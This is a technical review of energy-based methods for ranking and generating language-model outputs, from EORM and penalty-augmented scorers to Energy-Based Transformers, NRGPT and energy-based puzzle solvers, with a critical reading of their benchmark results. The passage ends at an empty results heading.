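In the tests, each language model wrote 256 solutions per problem and the program returned the one with the lowest energy. The table compares the accuracy of the returned solutions with that of the language model alone. The middle columns show results for an EORM trained only on solutions by the other four models.

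| Language model | GSM8K, alone | GSM8K, EORM trained on other models | GSM8K, EORM trained on all five | MATH, alone | MATH, EORM trained on other models | MATH, EORM trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.9% | 76.0% | 91.0% | 12.9% | 23.0% | 48.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.6% | 38.5% | 75.6% | 2.5% | 7.8% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 64.2% | 81.6% | 84.2% | 36.2% | 41.7% | 58.7% |
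| Llama 3 8B | 76.6% | 76.6% | 90.7% | 28.9% | 51.6% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5% | 90.2% | 92.8% | 63.4% | 63.8% | 65.8% |

Choosing the candidate with the lowest energy is riskier than resampling. Suppose a language model writes answer A 99% of the time and answer B 1% of the time, and A has energy 1 while B has energy 0. The residual model gives B a probability of about 3%. But among a thousand candidates, B is almost certain to appear, and choosing the lowest energy will then return it. If B is wrong and its low energy is a mistake, this selection turns a rare wrong answer into the usual one. This is an example of over-optimisation, which can happen with any learned verifier.

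### Ranking energies and reward models

EORM is an outcome reward model that learns from pairs of answers. Reward models that learn from comparisons are the most common kind, according to RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which calls them Bradley–Terry models. For one pair of answers, the usual reward-model loss and the EORM loss are

$$\log\big(1+\exp(r(x,y_-)-r(x,y_+))\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \log\big(1+\exp(E(x,y_+)-E(x,y_-))\big).$$

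An energy $E$ trained to rank answers is equivalent to a reward model $r = -E$. If an energy network had the sign of its last layer reversed and were trained as a reward model on the same pairs, training would change it in the same way as the original network, and both would choose the same candidates.

Jiang and colleagues accept that EORM is a type of outcome reward model, but they contrast its focus on relative quality with models that learn an absolute score. This distinguishes EORM from verifiers trained to label solutions one at a time, such as those of Cobbe and colleagues, but not from Bradley–Terry reward models, which also learn only relative quality.

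### The source of EORM's gains

The energy form cannot explain the improvement, so the improvement must come from the samples, the training data or the network. The number of samples clearly matters, because EORM chose from 256 solutions while the language model alone gave one answer. Most of the other baselines were fine-tuned versions of the same language models, not other ways of choosing from the same solutions. EORM beat most of them, but WizardMath, a fine-tuned Mistral, scored 55.4% on MATH against EORM's 48.8%. The main comparison omits both a majority vote over the 256 solutions and their Pass@256, so it can't be used to calculate the selection shortfall.

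A second set of tests used four other mathematics benchmarks, with 64 samples per question. One baseline was test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a language model on its own majority votes. EORM averaged 74.3% with Qwen2.5 and 49.9% with Llama 3, while test-time reinforcement learning averaged 73.5% and 46.5%.

EORM's gains also depended heavily on its training data. It improved on the language models by an average of 29 points on GSM8K and 23 on MATH, but by only 15 and 9 when it had not trained on solutions by the model being tested. The gain disappeared for Llama 3 on GSM8K. Jiang and colleagues report this result as a rise from 42.9% to 76.6%, but 42.9% is Mistral's score, and Llama 3 scored 76.6% without EORM. EORM evidently learned a good deal about patterns specific to particular models' solutions, which is useful to a developer who can retrain it for each new generator.

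Jiang and colleagues did not compare EORM with another reward model of equal size trained on the same solutions. A fair test of the training method would keep the network and data fixed and replace the pairwise loss with one computed separately for each solution from its label. A Bradley–Terry model would not provide this test because it would be the same network with the opposite sign.

GSM8K and MATH are also too easy to test current verifiers well. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that best-of-N selection raised accuracy on harder tasks, from 71.5% to 90.0% on AIME, from 52.0% to 73.3% on HMMT (another mathematics competition) and from 23.5% to 33.0% on SWE-bench Lite's software bugs.

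### Adding energies together

An energy becomes more useful when an answer has to meet several requirements. If $E_1$ is low for answers that meet one requirement and $E_2$ for answers that meet another, their sum is low only for answers that meet both. In terms of probabilities, adding energies multiplies the weights:

$$\exp(-E_1-E_2) = \exp(-E_1)\exp(-E_2).$$

Dai and Du treat the sum of energies as a logical "and". For "or" they use $-\log(\exp(-E_1)+\exp(-E_2))$, which is low if either energy is low. Suppose a traveller would accept either a train or a plane, and an answer has energy 0 for "goes by train" and 10 for "goes by plane". The sum is 10, which wrongly penalizes the answer, while the "or" energy is about 0.

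A developer can therefore add a new requirement without retraining the network that judges everything else. Reward models also allow this, since subtracting a penalty from a reward is the same calculation as adding energies, with the signs reversed. But the sum can misrank answers even when each part ranks them correctly on its own requirement. Dai and Du warn that the result depends on how accurate the parts are and on their relative scales.

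Suppose a traveller has a budget of \$1,000 and a language model writes three trip plans. A learned energy scores their quality, and a program calculates how much each exceeds the budget. The total energy is the quality energy plus a weight $\lambda$ times the overspend.

| Plan | Cost | Quality energy | Overspend, share of budget | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 2 | Total, overspend in dollars, λ = 1 |
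|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | \$1,300 | −2.0 | 0.30 | **−1.70** | −1.40 | 298.0 |
| B | \$1,010 | −1.5 | 0.01 | −1.49 | **−1.48** | 8.5 |
| C | \$700 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.5** |

With a weight of 1, the program returns plan A, which is \$300 over budget. With a weight of 2, it returns B, a good plan that is \$10 over. If the programmer measures the overspend in dollars instead of as a share of the budget, the penalty outweighs the quality energy and the program returns C, the worst plan of the three. Changing the scale of the learned energy can also change which plan is returned. If all the quality energies were twice as large, their order would stay the same, but with a weight of 2 the program would return A again.

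If the budget is an absolute limit, the program doesn't need to add energies. It can discard every plan that exceeds the budget and rank the rest. A weighted penalty is more useful when going slightly over is acceptable, or when no candidate meets every requirement and the program has to return the one that comes closest.

### Learned scorers with exact penalties

Manchingal and colleagues apply such a sum to the output of language models. Their energy is

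$$E(x,y) = \mu(x,y) + \lambda\sum_j w_j\,C_j(x,y),$$

where $\mu$ is a learned quality energy and each $C_j$ is a penalty that a program calculates exactly. A penalty is zero if the answer meets the requirement and grows with the size of the violation. The weights $w_j$ set the importance of each one.

The learned part consists of five scorers that share a frozen encoder with 149 million parameters. Each scorer has its own trainable weights, about 3% of the encoder's size. The scorers differ in which parts of the encoder they adjust and by how much, and each trains on a random 80% of the problems with the same pairwise loss as EORM. The average of their energies ranks the candidates, and the standard deviation measures how much the scorers disagree.

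Four open language models, with 7 to 26 billion parameters, each wrote 8 candidate answers per problem. The five benchmarks were GSM8K, Knights and Knaves, MuSR (reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries), TACO (competitive programming) and TravelPlanner (itineraries with budgets and other requirements). The table shows accuracy for the first four and an average violation score for TravelPlanner, from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

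| Selection method | GSM8K | MuSR | TACO | Knights and Knaves | TravelPlanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 92.7% | 56.3% | 46.6% | 58.7% | 0.231 |
| Majority vote | 97.3% | 64.4% | 36.4% | 56.4% | 0.096 |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 82.1% | 62.3% | 70.5% | 96.4% | 0.114 |
| Learned energy, plus any penalties | 97.0% | 67.7% | 88.6% | 99.9% | 0.046 |
| Oracle verifier | 98.5% | 86.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.028 |

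The small scorers beat a reward model 54 times their size on every benchmark, although the larger model's TravelPlanner figure covers only 20 of the 50 problems. But the scorers were trained on each benchmark's own training problems, with candidates from the same four language models, while the larger model was a general-purpose one. The comparison shows the value of training a verifier for a specific task. It doesn't show whether the energy form helped, because again there was no other reward model of the same size trained on the same data.

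The gains over a random candidate also depend on the mix of generators. On TACO the learned energy gained 42 points, because most candidates from the three weaker models were wrong. A random candidate from the strongest model, Gemma 4, would have been correct 89.8% of the time, slightly more often than the candidate with the lowest energy. On Knights and Knaves, Gemma 4 solved every puzzle alone. When all the MuSR candidates came from a single model, Qwen2.5 7B, selecting by energy reached only 53.6% accuracy, compared with 51.0% for a random choice. Most of the measured gain on these tasks therefore came from better candidates in the pool, and there is little evidence that the energy separates one model's right answers from its wrong ones.

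On TACO, the scorers at first learned to recognise which model had written a program, and they chose a Gemma program for 94% of the problems. Manchingal and colleagues had the other three models rewrite 40 correct Gemma programs in their own style without changing the logic, and the energy rose by 1.95 on average. Retraining the scorers' last layers on a balanced set of programs removed most of this bias. Manchingal and colleagues say that the correction did not reduce accuracy, but in their tables accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.6%.

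### Separating the penalties from the learned energy

GSM8K, MuSR and TACO had no penalties, so their results come entirely from the learned energy. TravelPlanner had five penalties, and the researchers tested each part alone. The table shows average violations overall and for four of the requirements.

| | Random plan | Learned energy only | Penalties only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.231 | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.046 |
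| Stays within budget | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.012 | 0.030 |
| Uses real transport routes | 0.232 | 0.062 | 0.003 | 0.058 |
| Includes all meals, hotels and sights | 0.260 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.031 |
| Avoids repeats | 0.148 | 0.000 | 0.080 | 0.022 |

The penalties alone worked best, and adding the learned energy made the overall result worse. The learned energy was good at requirements that are visible in the text, such as a missing meal or a restaurant that appears twice. It was poor at keeping to a budget, which requires adding up prices, something a program can do perfectly. A program also computed the penalty for invalid routes, by looking up each route in a database. This lookup is the main reason the system had fewer violations than Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote a single plan and often invented routes.

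On this benchmark, the scorers were trained to treat the eight plans with the lowest violation scores for each trip as good and the other 24 as bad. They therefore learned to approximate violations that the program can calculate, so the learned energy is not an independent measure of quality. Adding it to the calculated violation score counts some requirements twice.

The violation score might also miss real improvements because it doesn't measure how pleasant an itinerary is. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the selected plans 3.86 out of 5 on average and the plans with the fewest violations 3.67. This suggests that the learned energy captures something the score leaves out, but the researchers don't report ratings for plans chosen by the penalties alone.

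Knights and Knaves is a clearer case, because a program can check every statement in a puzzle without error. Every puzzle had at least one correct candidate, so the checker alone would have solved all 700, whereas the full system solved 699.

### Disagreement as a sign of error

If the scorers disagree about the chosen candidate, the system can ask for more candidates or decline to answer. Manchingal and colleagues measured how well disagreement identifies wrong choices using AUROC, which here is the probability that the scorers disagree more about a wrong choice than about a right one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC was 0.62 on TravelPlanner, 0.54 on GSM8K, 0.51 on TACO and 0.44 on MuSR. It was 0.87 on Knights and Knaves, but that figure is based on only one wrong choice.

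Declining the 40% of trips on which the five scorers disagreed most raised the share of plans without violations from 28.0% (14 of 50) to 36.7% (11 of 30). On MuSR, declining the 30% of problems with the most disagreement lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 61.9%. The scorers share an encoder and most of their training data, so they can agree on the same wrong answer, and low disagreement then gives no warning of the error. One scorer did about as well as the average of five on every benchmark except TravelPlanner, where the average found two more plans without violations.

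### Answers that nobody sampled

A reranker can only return one of the candidates it receives. In these experiments, 14% of the MuSR problems had no correct candidate among the 32, and 58% of the trips had no plan free of violations. Even a perfect energy would have failed on all of these. Drawing more samples helps only if the language model sometimes generates a correct answer.

Manchingal and colleagues partly get around this limit with a second round of candidates. When the best plan breaks a requirement, the system describes the problem to a language model, which writes eight more. In a test with one generator, this produced acceptable plans for three more of the 50 trips. On GSM8K, where the feedback could not identify the error, the second round lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The new answers still come from the language model, and the energy only determines when to request them and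 which to return. The program has to use the energy to change candidates, not just rank them, to get an answer that the language model would not have written.

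## Language models that predict by lowering an energy

In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2026) wanted a language model that, after training only on ordinary text, could use more computation on a difficult prediction and check its own predictions. Their Energy-Based Transformer (EBT) uses an energy both to score a prediction and to change it. Each prediction concerns a single token, so the model searches over possible next-token probabilities instead of possible answers.

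### How an Energy-Based Transformer predicts a token

An ordinary Transformer reads the text so far and outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. An EBT takes a set of scores as part of its input and outputs one number, the energy of those scores in that context. To predict the next token, the program takes these steps:

1. It gives each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary a random score.
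2. It turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, then combines the network's vectors for all the tokens into one vector, weighted by these probabilities.
3. It runs the Transformer on the text so far and this vector to get an energy.
4. It calculates how the energy would change if each score rose slightly, and moves all the scores in the direction that lowers the energy.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, usually two or three times in all, and takes the softmax of the final scores as its prediction.

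If $x$ is the text so far, $s_i$ the list of scores after $i$ steps and $\theta$ the network's parameters, each step is

$$s_{i+1} = s_i - \alpha\,\frac{\partial E_\theta(x, s_i)}{\partial s_i},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the vocabulary contains only "Paris" and "London". Random starting scores of 0.2 for "Paris" and 0.5 for "London" give "Paris" a probability of 43%. If the energy decreases as the prediction shifts towards "Paris", one step might change the scores to 1.7 and −0.3, raising the probability of "Paris" to 88%, and a second might change them to 2.3 and −0.7, raising it to 95%.

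The program then picks a token using these probabilities and repeats the process for the next one. An EBT that writes text this way is therefore still an autoregressive language model, and differs from the others only in how it computes each token's probabilities.

### Training through the descent

Training compares the final prediction with the token that came next, using the ordinary next-token loss. In the example, the loss is $-\log 0.95$, or about 0.05. Residual energies and the Energy Outcome Reward Model needed wrong examples whose energy training could raise, but an EBT needs none. It learns an energy whose slope leads from random scores to the right token.

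To adjust the parameters, the program has to work out how each one affects that slope. For a single step, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = -\alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_1}\,\frac{\partial^2 E_\theta(x,s_0)}{\partial s_0\,\partial\theta}.$$

The last factor is a second-order derivative, the derivative of a derivative. In full, it would be a table with 50,277 rows and a column for every parameter. Training only requires the product of this table with a vector, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

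Even so, Gladstone and colleagues estimate that training an EBT with two steps per prediction took about 6.7 times as much computation as training an ordinary Transformer of the same size on the same text. For a network with $N$ parameters, ordinary training takes about $6N$ arithmetic operations per token, $2N$ to compute the output and $4N$ to compute the gradient. An energy step needs two gradients, so it takes $10N$. An EBT also processes every position twice, once as context for later tokens and once as a prediction, which doubles this to $20N$ per step, or $40N$ for two steps.

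Training was also unstable. The results depended heavily on the step size, and the researchers could not train with more than two or three steps. The design does not fit existing language models, so they had to train every EBT from scratch.

Three additions during training made longer searches work better afterwards:

- **Random noise.** After each step, the program adds random numbers to the scores. Otherwise the energy would learn a useful slope only along the direct route to the answer.
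- **A replay buffer.** The program stores earlier predictions and continues some of them instead of starting afresh. This imitates a longer descent and shapes the energy near its lowest point.
- **Random step sizes and numbers of steps.** These stop the network from relying on one fixed route.

Gladstone and colleagues removed these additions in turn and tested the models on Dyck Languages, a task that requires closing brackets in the right order. The table shows the percentage improvement in perplexity when the model took more steps, and when it also made several predictions and chose the one with the lowest energy.

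| Training | More steps | More steps and lowest energy |
|---|---|---|
| All additions | 7.2% | 18.7% |
| No random noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| No replay buffer | 14.8% | 17.8% |
| Fixed number of steps | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Fixed step size | −1.5% | 0.2% |

Choosing among several predictions by their energy raised the full version's score by 11.5 points, but the model trained without noise came within 1.5 points of the resulting score by taking more steps with a single prediction. So much of the benefit of choosing came from making up for the noise, and it required computing several predictions for every token.

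### Faster scaling and the case for larger models

The baseline in the language experiments was Transformer++, an improved Transformer recipe that resembles Llama 2. Gladstone and colleagues compared scaling rates, meaning how steeply the error falls as data, model size or another resource grows. EBTs had the higher rate on all six measures tested, by up to 35% for data but only slightly for parameters and total computation.

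An EBT with a higher scaling rate than an ordinary model can still have a higher error at the sizes tested. Suppose the ordinary model's error falls in proportion to $D^{-0.10}$, where $D$ is the amount of data, and the EBT's falls in proportion to $D^{-0.135}$, a rate 35% higher. If the EBT's error starts 10% higher, it catches up after 15 times as much data; if it starts 30% higher, it needs 1,800 times as much. If its error starts 10% higher but its rate is only 5% higher, it needs about 190 million times as much. Small differences in the fitted curves therefore determine whether an EBT would overtake an ordinary model in practice, and for someone with a fixed budget, the curve of error against computation matters most.

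Gladstone and colleagues expect EBTs to be significantly better at the scale of modern language models, which they put at 1,000 times the data and 1,000 times the parameters. They argue that EBTs were ahead on every measure even with settings tuned for ordinary Transformers, so better settings could widen the lead. They also believe that checking a prediction is easier to learn in a general way than producing one.

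The experiments on model size covered networks of about 6 to 400 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The data comparison mainly used the smallest networks. To save computation, all the models read only 256 tokens at a time in most experiments and had narrower internal layers than usual, so the baseline was not quite standard. Gladstone and colleagues cite a survey which found that small changes in settings can reverse conclusions about scaling.

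Most of these scaling experiments also used EBTs without the noise, the replay buffer or the random steps. A version with all three had a higher error but a similar or slightly higher scaling rate. The two best-known results, the 35% faster scaling and the gains from extra computation described below, therefore come from models trained differently.

### More computation for each token

Gladstone and colleagues used perplexity to measure the benefit of extra computation. By taking more steps and choosing among several predictions, an EBT improved its perplexity by up to 29% on text unlike its training data. If perplexity falls from 100 to 71, the typical probability of the correct next token rises from 1.0% to 1.4%.

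The ordinary Transformer did not improve, because it can make only one pass per token. Larger language models use extra computation by writing out their reasoning, but the models in this experiment were too small to benefit from doing so. Gladstone and colleagues expect both kinds of model to benefit equally at larger sizes. The 29% is therefore a gain over a model that could not use the extra computation, and the experiment does not test a larger ordinary Transformer that could.

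The gain was larger on text less like the training data, with a roughly linear trend across five datasets. The table compares the perplexity of one EBT and one ordinary Transformer trained with the same setup (lower is better).

| Text | Transformer++ | EBT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 31.36 | 33.43 | 7% worse |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 49.6 | 43.3 | 13% better |
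| SQuAD, reading comprehension | 52.3 | 53.1 | 2% worse |
| Elementary mathematics questions | 79.8 | 72.6 | 9% better |
| Dyck Languages | 131.5 | 125.3 | 5% better |

The EBT was worse on familiar text but better on three of the four other sets, which suggests that it generalised better. But the comparison covers only one pair of small models, and another training run might change the smaller differences. The GSM8K figure means that the EBT gave a higher probability to the text of the problems and their solutions, not that it solved more of them.

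### Choosing the prediction with the lowest energy

An EBT can make several predictions for the same token from different random starts and keep the one with the lowest energy. Gladstone and colleagues call this self-verification and compare it to best-of-N. With five predictions per token, the improvement in perplexity grew from 4–8% early in training to 10–14% later. They extrapolate this trend to the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 and predict much larger gains.

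However, Gladstone and colleagues found this trend only on Dyck Languages, not on their other benchmarks, and suggest that perplexity may be an uneven measure of progress. On text similar to the training data, they found that choosing among ten predictions instead of two helped more as training went on. Early in training, ten predictions sometimes gave a worse result than two, probably because a larger set was more likely to include a bad prediction with a mistakenly low energy. This is the same over-optimisation that affects learned verifiers, and more training reduced it.

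*Energy-guided Recursive Model* comes closest to an independent test. It trained its own EBT with about 45 million parameters. The test had eight predictions available for each token in 33,000 documents.

| Method | Perplexity | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 44.189 | |
| Lowest energy | 44.180 | 0.02% |
| Average of all eight | 44.147 | 0.09% |
| Average corrected with stored text | 43.419 | 1.74% |

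Choosing by energy helped less than averaging, which does not use the energy. The last method did best because it added information about which tokens had followed similar phrases in other documents and earlier in the same one. Making the network larger helped more than any of these methods. An EBT with eight layers instead of six had a perplexity of 42.166 with one prediction.

This doesn't refute the original result, because the conditions were less favourable. The model trained on about 0.9 billion tokens, while the EBTs in the original experiments on extra computation trained on about 33 billion. The test text was similar to the training text, and Gladstone and colleagues found the smallest gains on such text. The study selected a whole series of predictions by their total energy, whereas the original method selects a prediction for each token separately. The eight predictions may also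 have been too similar for the choice between them to matter much, since even averaging them hardly helped.

The original paper's ICLR abstract repeats the preprint's main figures, including the 35% and the 29%. *Energy-guided Recursive Model* did not compare its EBT with an ordinary Transformer, so it does not test the claim that EBTs scale faster.

### Checking a token and checking an answer

Here, the model chooses the lowest-energy set of probabilities for one token, rather than the lowest-energy finished answer. The best set most closely matches how often each token actually follows such a text. That set may be a good forecast even if the program then picks the wrong token.

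The coat that starts at \$100 costs \$96 after a 20% discount and then a 20% increase. An EBT that has learned the false rule about discounts might give "100" a probability of 70% and the correct "96" only 20%. Starting again from other random scores would give similar figures, perhaps 68% or 72% for "100". Keeping the set of scores with the lowest energy would refine the forecast without correcting the rule. Once the model had written "100", the rest of the sentence would be easy to predict, and the later predictions might not reveal the mistake.

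Adding up the energies of all the tokens would give a score for a whole answer, but training does not make this score reliable. If the energy of every prediction in one context rose by 10, the slopes would stay the same, and so would the predictions and the loss. Training therefore does not determine how energies in different contexts compare. In the examples that Gladstone and colleagues plot, energies are still low for predictable words such as "the" and "but", high for "fox" and "problem", and lower for familiar text than for random text. A sum of such energies would measure how predictable an answer is, and would tend to favour a common mistake over a rare correct solution.

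Gladstone and colleagues reported perplexity because their small language models would not have achieved high accuracy on many of the benchmarks. They did not test whether the energy can be used to pick a correct solution from a set of samples, so their results give neither a verification gain nor a selection shortfall. They suggest using EBTs to check the predictions of ordinary models, which would come closer to measuring these quantities.

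They also hope that a model trained to verify will understand what it generates. That would resolve the Generative AI Paradox, in which models write better than people but are worse at picking the right answer. Their evidence for better understanding comes from an EBT and a diffusion model, a standard type of image generator, that they trained to remove noise from pictures. They tested how well a simple classifier could identify the objects in photographs from each network's internal activations. The classifier was right 5.3% of the time with the EBT and 0.3% with the diffusion model. Guessing among the 1,000 categories would be right 0.1% of the time. The EBT had learned more about objects, but the test didn't measure whether it could judge its own images, let alone solutions to problems.

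Applying the same descent to complete answers could also be difficult because many problems have several correct solutions, and an average of two solutions is usually not a solution. When Gladstone and colleagues trained EBTs to generate images from captions, the results were often blurred. Hundreds of different pictures fit a caption such as "giraffe with a long neck", and the training method tends to merge them into one low-energy region around their average. Predicting a single token avoids this problem because a set of token probabilities can represent several possible continuations at once.

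### A Transformer layer as a step on an energy surface

An EBT wraps a search around a Transformer. Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *NRGPT*, instead reinterpret what happens inside one. In an ordinary Transformer, each token has a vector that changes a little in every layer, and the final vector determines the prediction. In NRGPT, each change follows the slope of an energy. With a single attention head, the energy for position $A$ in the text is

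$$E_A = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{B<A}\exp\big(\beta\, g_B^{\top} J g_A\big) \;-\; g_A^{\top} W_2\,\sigma(W_1 g_A),$$

where $g_A$ is the vector at that position after rescaling to a standard size, $J$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The slope of the first term is a weighted average of the earlier tokens' vectors, multiplied by a matrix, which is also the form of a Transformer's attention. The slope of the second term resembles a Transformer's other main component, the feed-forward network. Moving along the slope is therefore much like passing through a layer. Since the energy stays the same at every step, all the layers have to share their weights.

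The vector at each position starts as the current token's vector and moves towards the next token's. A learned matrix $\eta$ sets the direction and size of the steps. Dehmamy and colleagues prove that for some choices of $\eta$, the energy at a position must fall once the earlier positions have settled. Before that it can rise, because it depends on vectors that are still changing, so the energy is an unreliable signal for when to stop. Settling one position at a time would solve this problem but would give up the parallel processing that makes Transformers fast to train. The models that performed best did not necessarily lower the energy.

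The experiments included as a control a recurrent GPT, an ordinary Transformer that also reuses one layer. Comparing it with NRGPT separates the effect of the energy from the effect of sharing weights. On nested arithmetic, such as finding the maximum, median or sum of lists, NRGPT needed 24,000 to 30,000 parameters to learn the task, and the recurrent GPT needed 23,000. On Shakespeare's plays, the two reached similar losses, and NRGPT was less prone to memorising the training text.

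The differences were larger on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The table converts the validation losses into perplexities.

| Model | Parameters, same width | Perplexity | Parameters, similar total | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 124M | 18.6 | 124M | 18.7 |
| Recurrent GPT | 85M | 31.6 | 126M | 21.8 |
| NRGPT | 90M | 32.0 | 128M | 27.1 |

At the same width, NRGPT nearly matched the recurrent GPT, but both were far behind the ordinary GPT, which had separate weights for each layer. With a similar number of parameters, the recurrent GPT closed most of the gap with the ordinary GPT, but NRGPT did not. The energy form therefore seems to have made prediction worse in this comparison, although NRGPT was also harder to tune.

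NRGPT scored 29.3% on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, slightly above GPT's 28.0% and the recurrent GPT's 26.0%. Guessing gives 25%, and Dehmamy and colleagues advise caution about differences between such low scores.

Each NRGPT layer took up to twice as much computation as a recurrent GPT layer with the same number of parameters. This increase is much smaller than for an EBT, because the slope can be written as a formula and computed like an ordinary layer. Dehmamy and colleagues hope that an explicit energy will let developers search for alternative answers or add terms that discourage harmful ones. They did not test either idea, and they did not use the energy to choose between answers.

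### Adjusting a hidden state before each token

Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the largest energy-based models of the three designs. Their Energy-Based Foundation Models (EBFMs), released in October 2026 as OpenEBFM, have 268 million to 1.03 billion parameters and were trained on up to 10 billion tokens.

An EBFM applies the energy to a hidden vector $z$ instead of to token scores. Before each token, the program fills $z$ with random numbers, runs the Transformer on the text and $z$ to get an energy, and moves $z$ one gradient step to lower the energy. It then runs the same Transformer with the new $z$ to get ordinary next-token probabilities. As with an EBT, the only training signal is the next-token loss, and training requires second-order derivatives.

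Pu and colleagues compared EBFMs with ordinary GPTs on three collections of web text, using 19 question-answering tasks. The table gives the average accuracy for the smallest and largest models.

| Training text | Smallest GPT | Smallest EBFM | Largest GPT | Largest EBFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClimbMix | 33.8% | 35.1% | 36.1% | 40.3% |
| DCLM | 36.1% | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.7% |
| FineWeb | 36.3% | 35.9% | 39.5% | 43.9% |

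The advantage grew from almost nothing to more than 4 points. On most tasks with more than 500 questions, the GPTs' scores are multiples of 0.2%, while the EBFMs' are not. This suggests that the GPTs answered samples of 500 questions and the EBFMs answered the full sets. Sampling adds an error of roughly half a point to the GPTs' averages, too little to explain the difference for the largest models.

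In a separate comparison, Pu and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText and measured bits per byte, a version of the next-token loss that adjusts for different tokenisers. The EBFM averaged 1.35 on seven other text datasets and the GPT averaged 1.37 (lower is better), though the EBFM did worse on one of them, LAMBADA.

These comparisons give both models the same number of training tokens, not the same amount of computation. On ClimbMix, EBFMs needed 3.5 to 5.1 billion tokens to match GPTs trained on 7 billion. (The paper also gives the savings as 0.67 to 2.24 billion tokens, which does not fit these figures.) By the same accounting as for EBTs, training with a single energy step takes about 3.3 times as much computation per token, and an EBFM needs another pass to make its prediction. Even with half the tokens, it would use more computation than the GPT.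 Pu and colleagues plot error against model size at fixed amounts of computation, but only for EBFMs. EBFMs could still be worthwhile where text is scarcer than computation.

The comparison also does not show whether the energy produced the gain. An EBFM runs its network twice for each token, and an ordinary Transformer might also improve if it ran twice and passed a hidden vector from the first run to the second. A control of this kind, like the recurrent GPT in the NRGPT experiments, would separate the two explanations.

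Second-order derivatives also limit the size of the models. Developers usually split large language models across many processors to train them, but the standard software for this does not yet support second-order derivatives efficiently. Pu and colleagues therefore had to fit a complete copy of the model in the memory of each Nvidia H200 processor.

Pu and colleagues do not use the energy to judge answers in any of their experiments. The energy scores the hidden vector before the model has chosen a token, so it cannot directly compare two tokens or two solutions. They propose a future version that would optimise a whole sentence at once and could account for consistency over a longer passage.

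## Energy-based solvers for puzzles

Energy-based language models predict one token at a time by lowering an energy. In a puzzle such as Sudoku, the answer has a fixed number of cells, so a solver can start with a rough guess at the whole grid and adjust all of it at once to lower the energy. The solver uses the energy both to find answers and to judge them. In one recent system, when the candidates included a correct answer, the one with the lowest energy was almost always correct.

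### Solving by lowering an energy

A Sudoku cell contains a whole digit, so there is no small step from a 5 to a 6. Solvers get around this by giving each cell a set of numbers that can change gradually, such as a probability for each digit. Consider a row of two cells that must contain the digits 1 and 2 once each. Let $p$ be the probability that the first cell contains a 1, and $q$ the probability that the second does. One suitable energy is the probability that the two cells match:

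$$E = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

The energy is 0 for the two valid rows and 1 when both cells contain the same digit. Its slope is $2q-1$ with respect to $p$ and $2p-1$ with respect to $q$. Suppose the program starts at $p=0.6$ and $q=0.5$, uses a step size of 1 and keeps both probabilities between 0 and 1. It moves to (0.6, 0.3), then (1, 0.1), then (1, 0), and the energy falls from 0.5 to 0.46, 0.1 and 0. The answer is a 1 followed by a 2.

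If the program starts at $p=q=0.5$, both slopes are zero, so it stops immediately without choosing either digit. Reaching a flat point on the energy surface therefore doesn't mean the program has solved the puzzle. A small random push gets it moving.

For real puzzles, a network learns the energy from examples. In 2022, Du and colleagues ran the descent during training and adjusted the network so that the descent ended at the right answer. As with Energy-Based Transformers, this takes a lot of computation and can be unstable. In 2024, Du, Mao and Tenenbaum instead added noise to correct answers and trained the slope of the energy to point back towards them. They used a series of energy surfaces, from smooth to sharp, and included a loss that raised the energy of wrong answers.

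### Energy-Based Reasoners

Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, apply the descent to a hidden state instead of the answer. They started from looped networks, which apply the same few layers repeatedly to a hidden state. Small looped networks were already good at hard Sudoku puzzles, but they needed a separate rule or component to determine when to stop and which of several answers to return. An Energy-Based Reasoner (EBR) uses its energy to determine both and to update the hidden state.

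For Sudoku, the hidden state $z$ consists of 256 numbers for each of the 81 cells. Two Transformer layers take the puzzle and the state as input, and a small output layer produces one number per cell. The energy is the sum of these numbers.

The program fills $z$ with random numbers and repeatedly updates it by gradient descent on the energy, as an Energy-Based Transformer does with its token scores. It adds some noise before each step and rescales the state afterwards to keep it from growing without limit. A final layer converts each cell's numbers into a digit. The program stops when the gradient is nearly zero, or after 64 rounds of 21 steps. To generate several candidates, it restarts from different random numbers, then returns the answer whose final state has the lowest energy.

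Training runs the same descent on solved puzzles and compares the digits near the end of each round with the solution. Since a state can settle on a wrong answer, Chen and colleagues added a convergence loss. If $r$ is the average relative change in the state per step at the end of a round, the formula

$$c = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(\delta - r)/\kappa\big)}$$

gives a score close to 1 when the state has settled. The loss is $-\log c$ if the answer is correct and $-\log(1-c)$ if it is wrong. With the Sudoku settings, $\delta = 0.25$ and $\kappa = 0.05$, a state that still changes by 15% per step scores 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 for a correct answer and 2.13 for a wrong one. Training therefore pushes states with correct answers to settle and states with wrong answers to keep moving.

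An EBR learns from whether its own answers are correct, as an outcome reward model does, whereas an Energy-Based Transformer learns only to predict the next token. Neither loss directly compares the energies of right and wrong answers. But all candidate answers to a puzzle lie on the same energy surface, so the slopes that lead to correct answers also determine which final state has lower energy.

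### Results on Sudoku, mazes and queens

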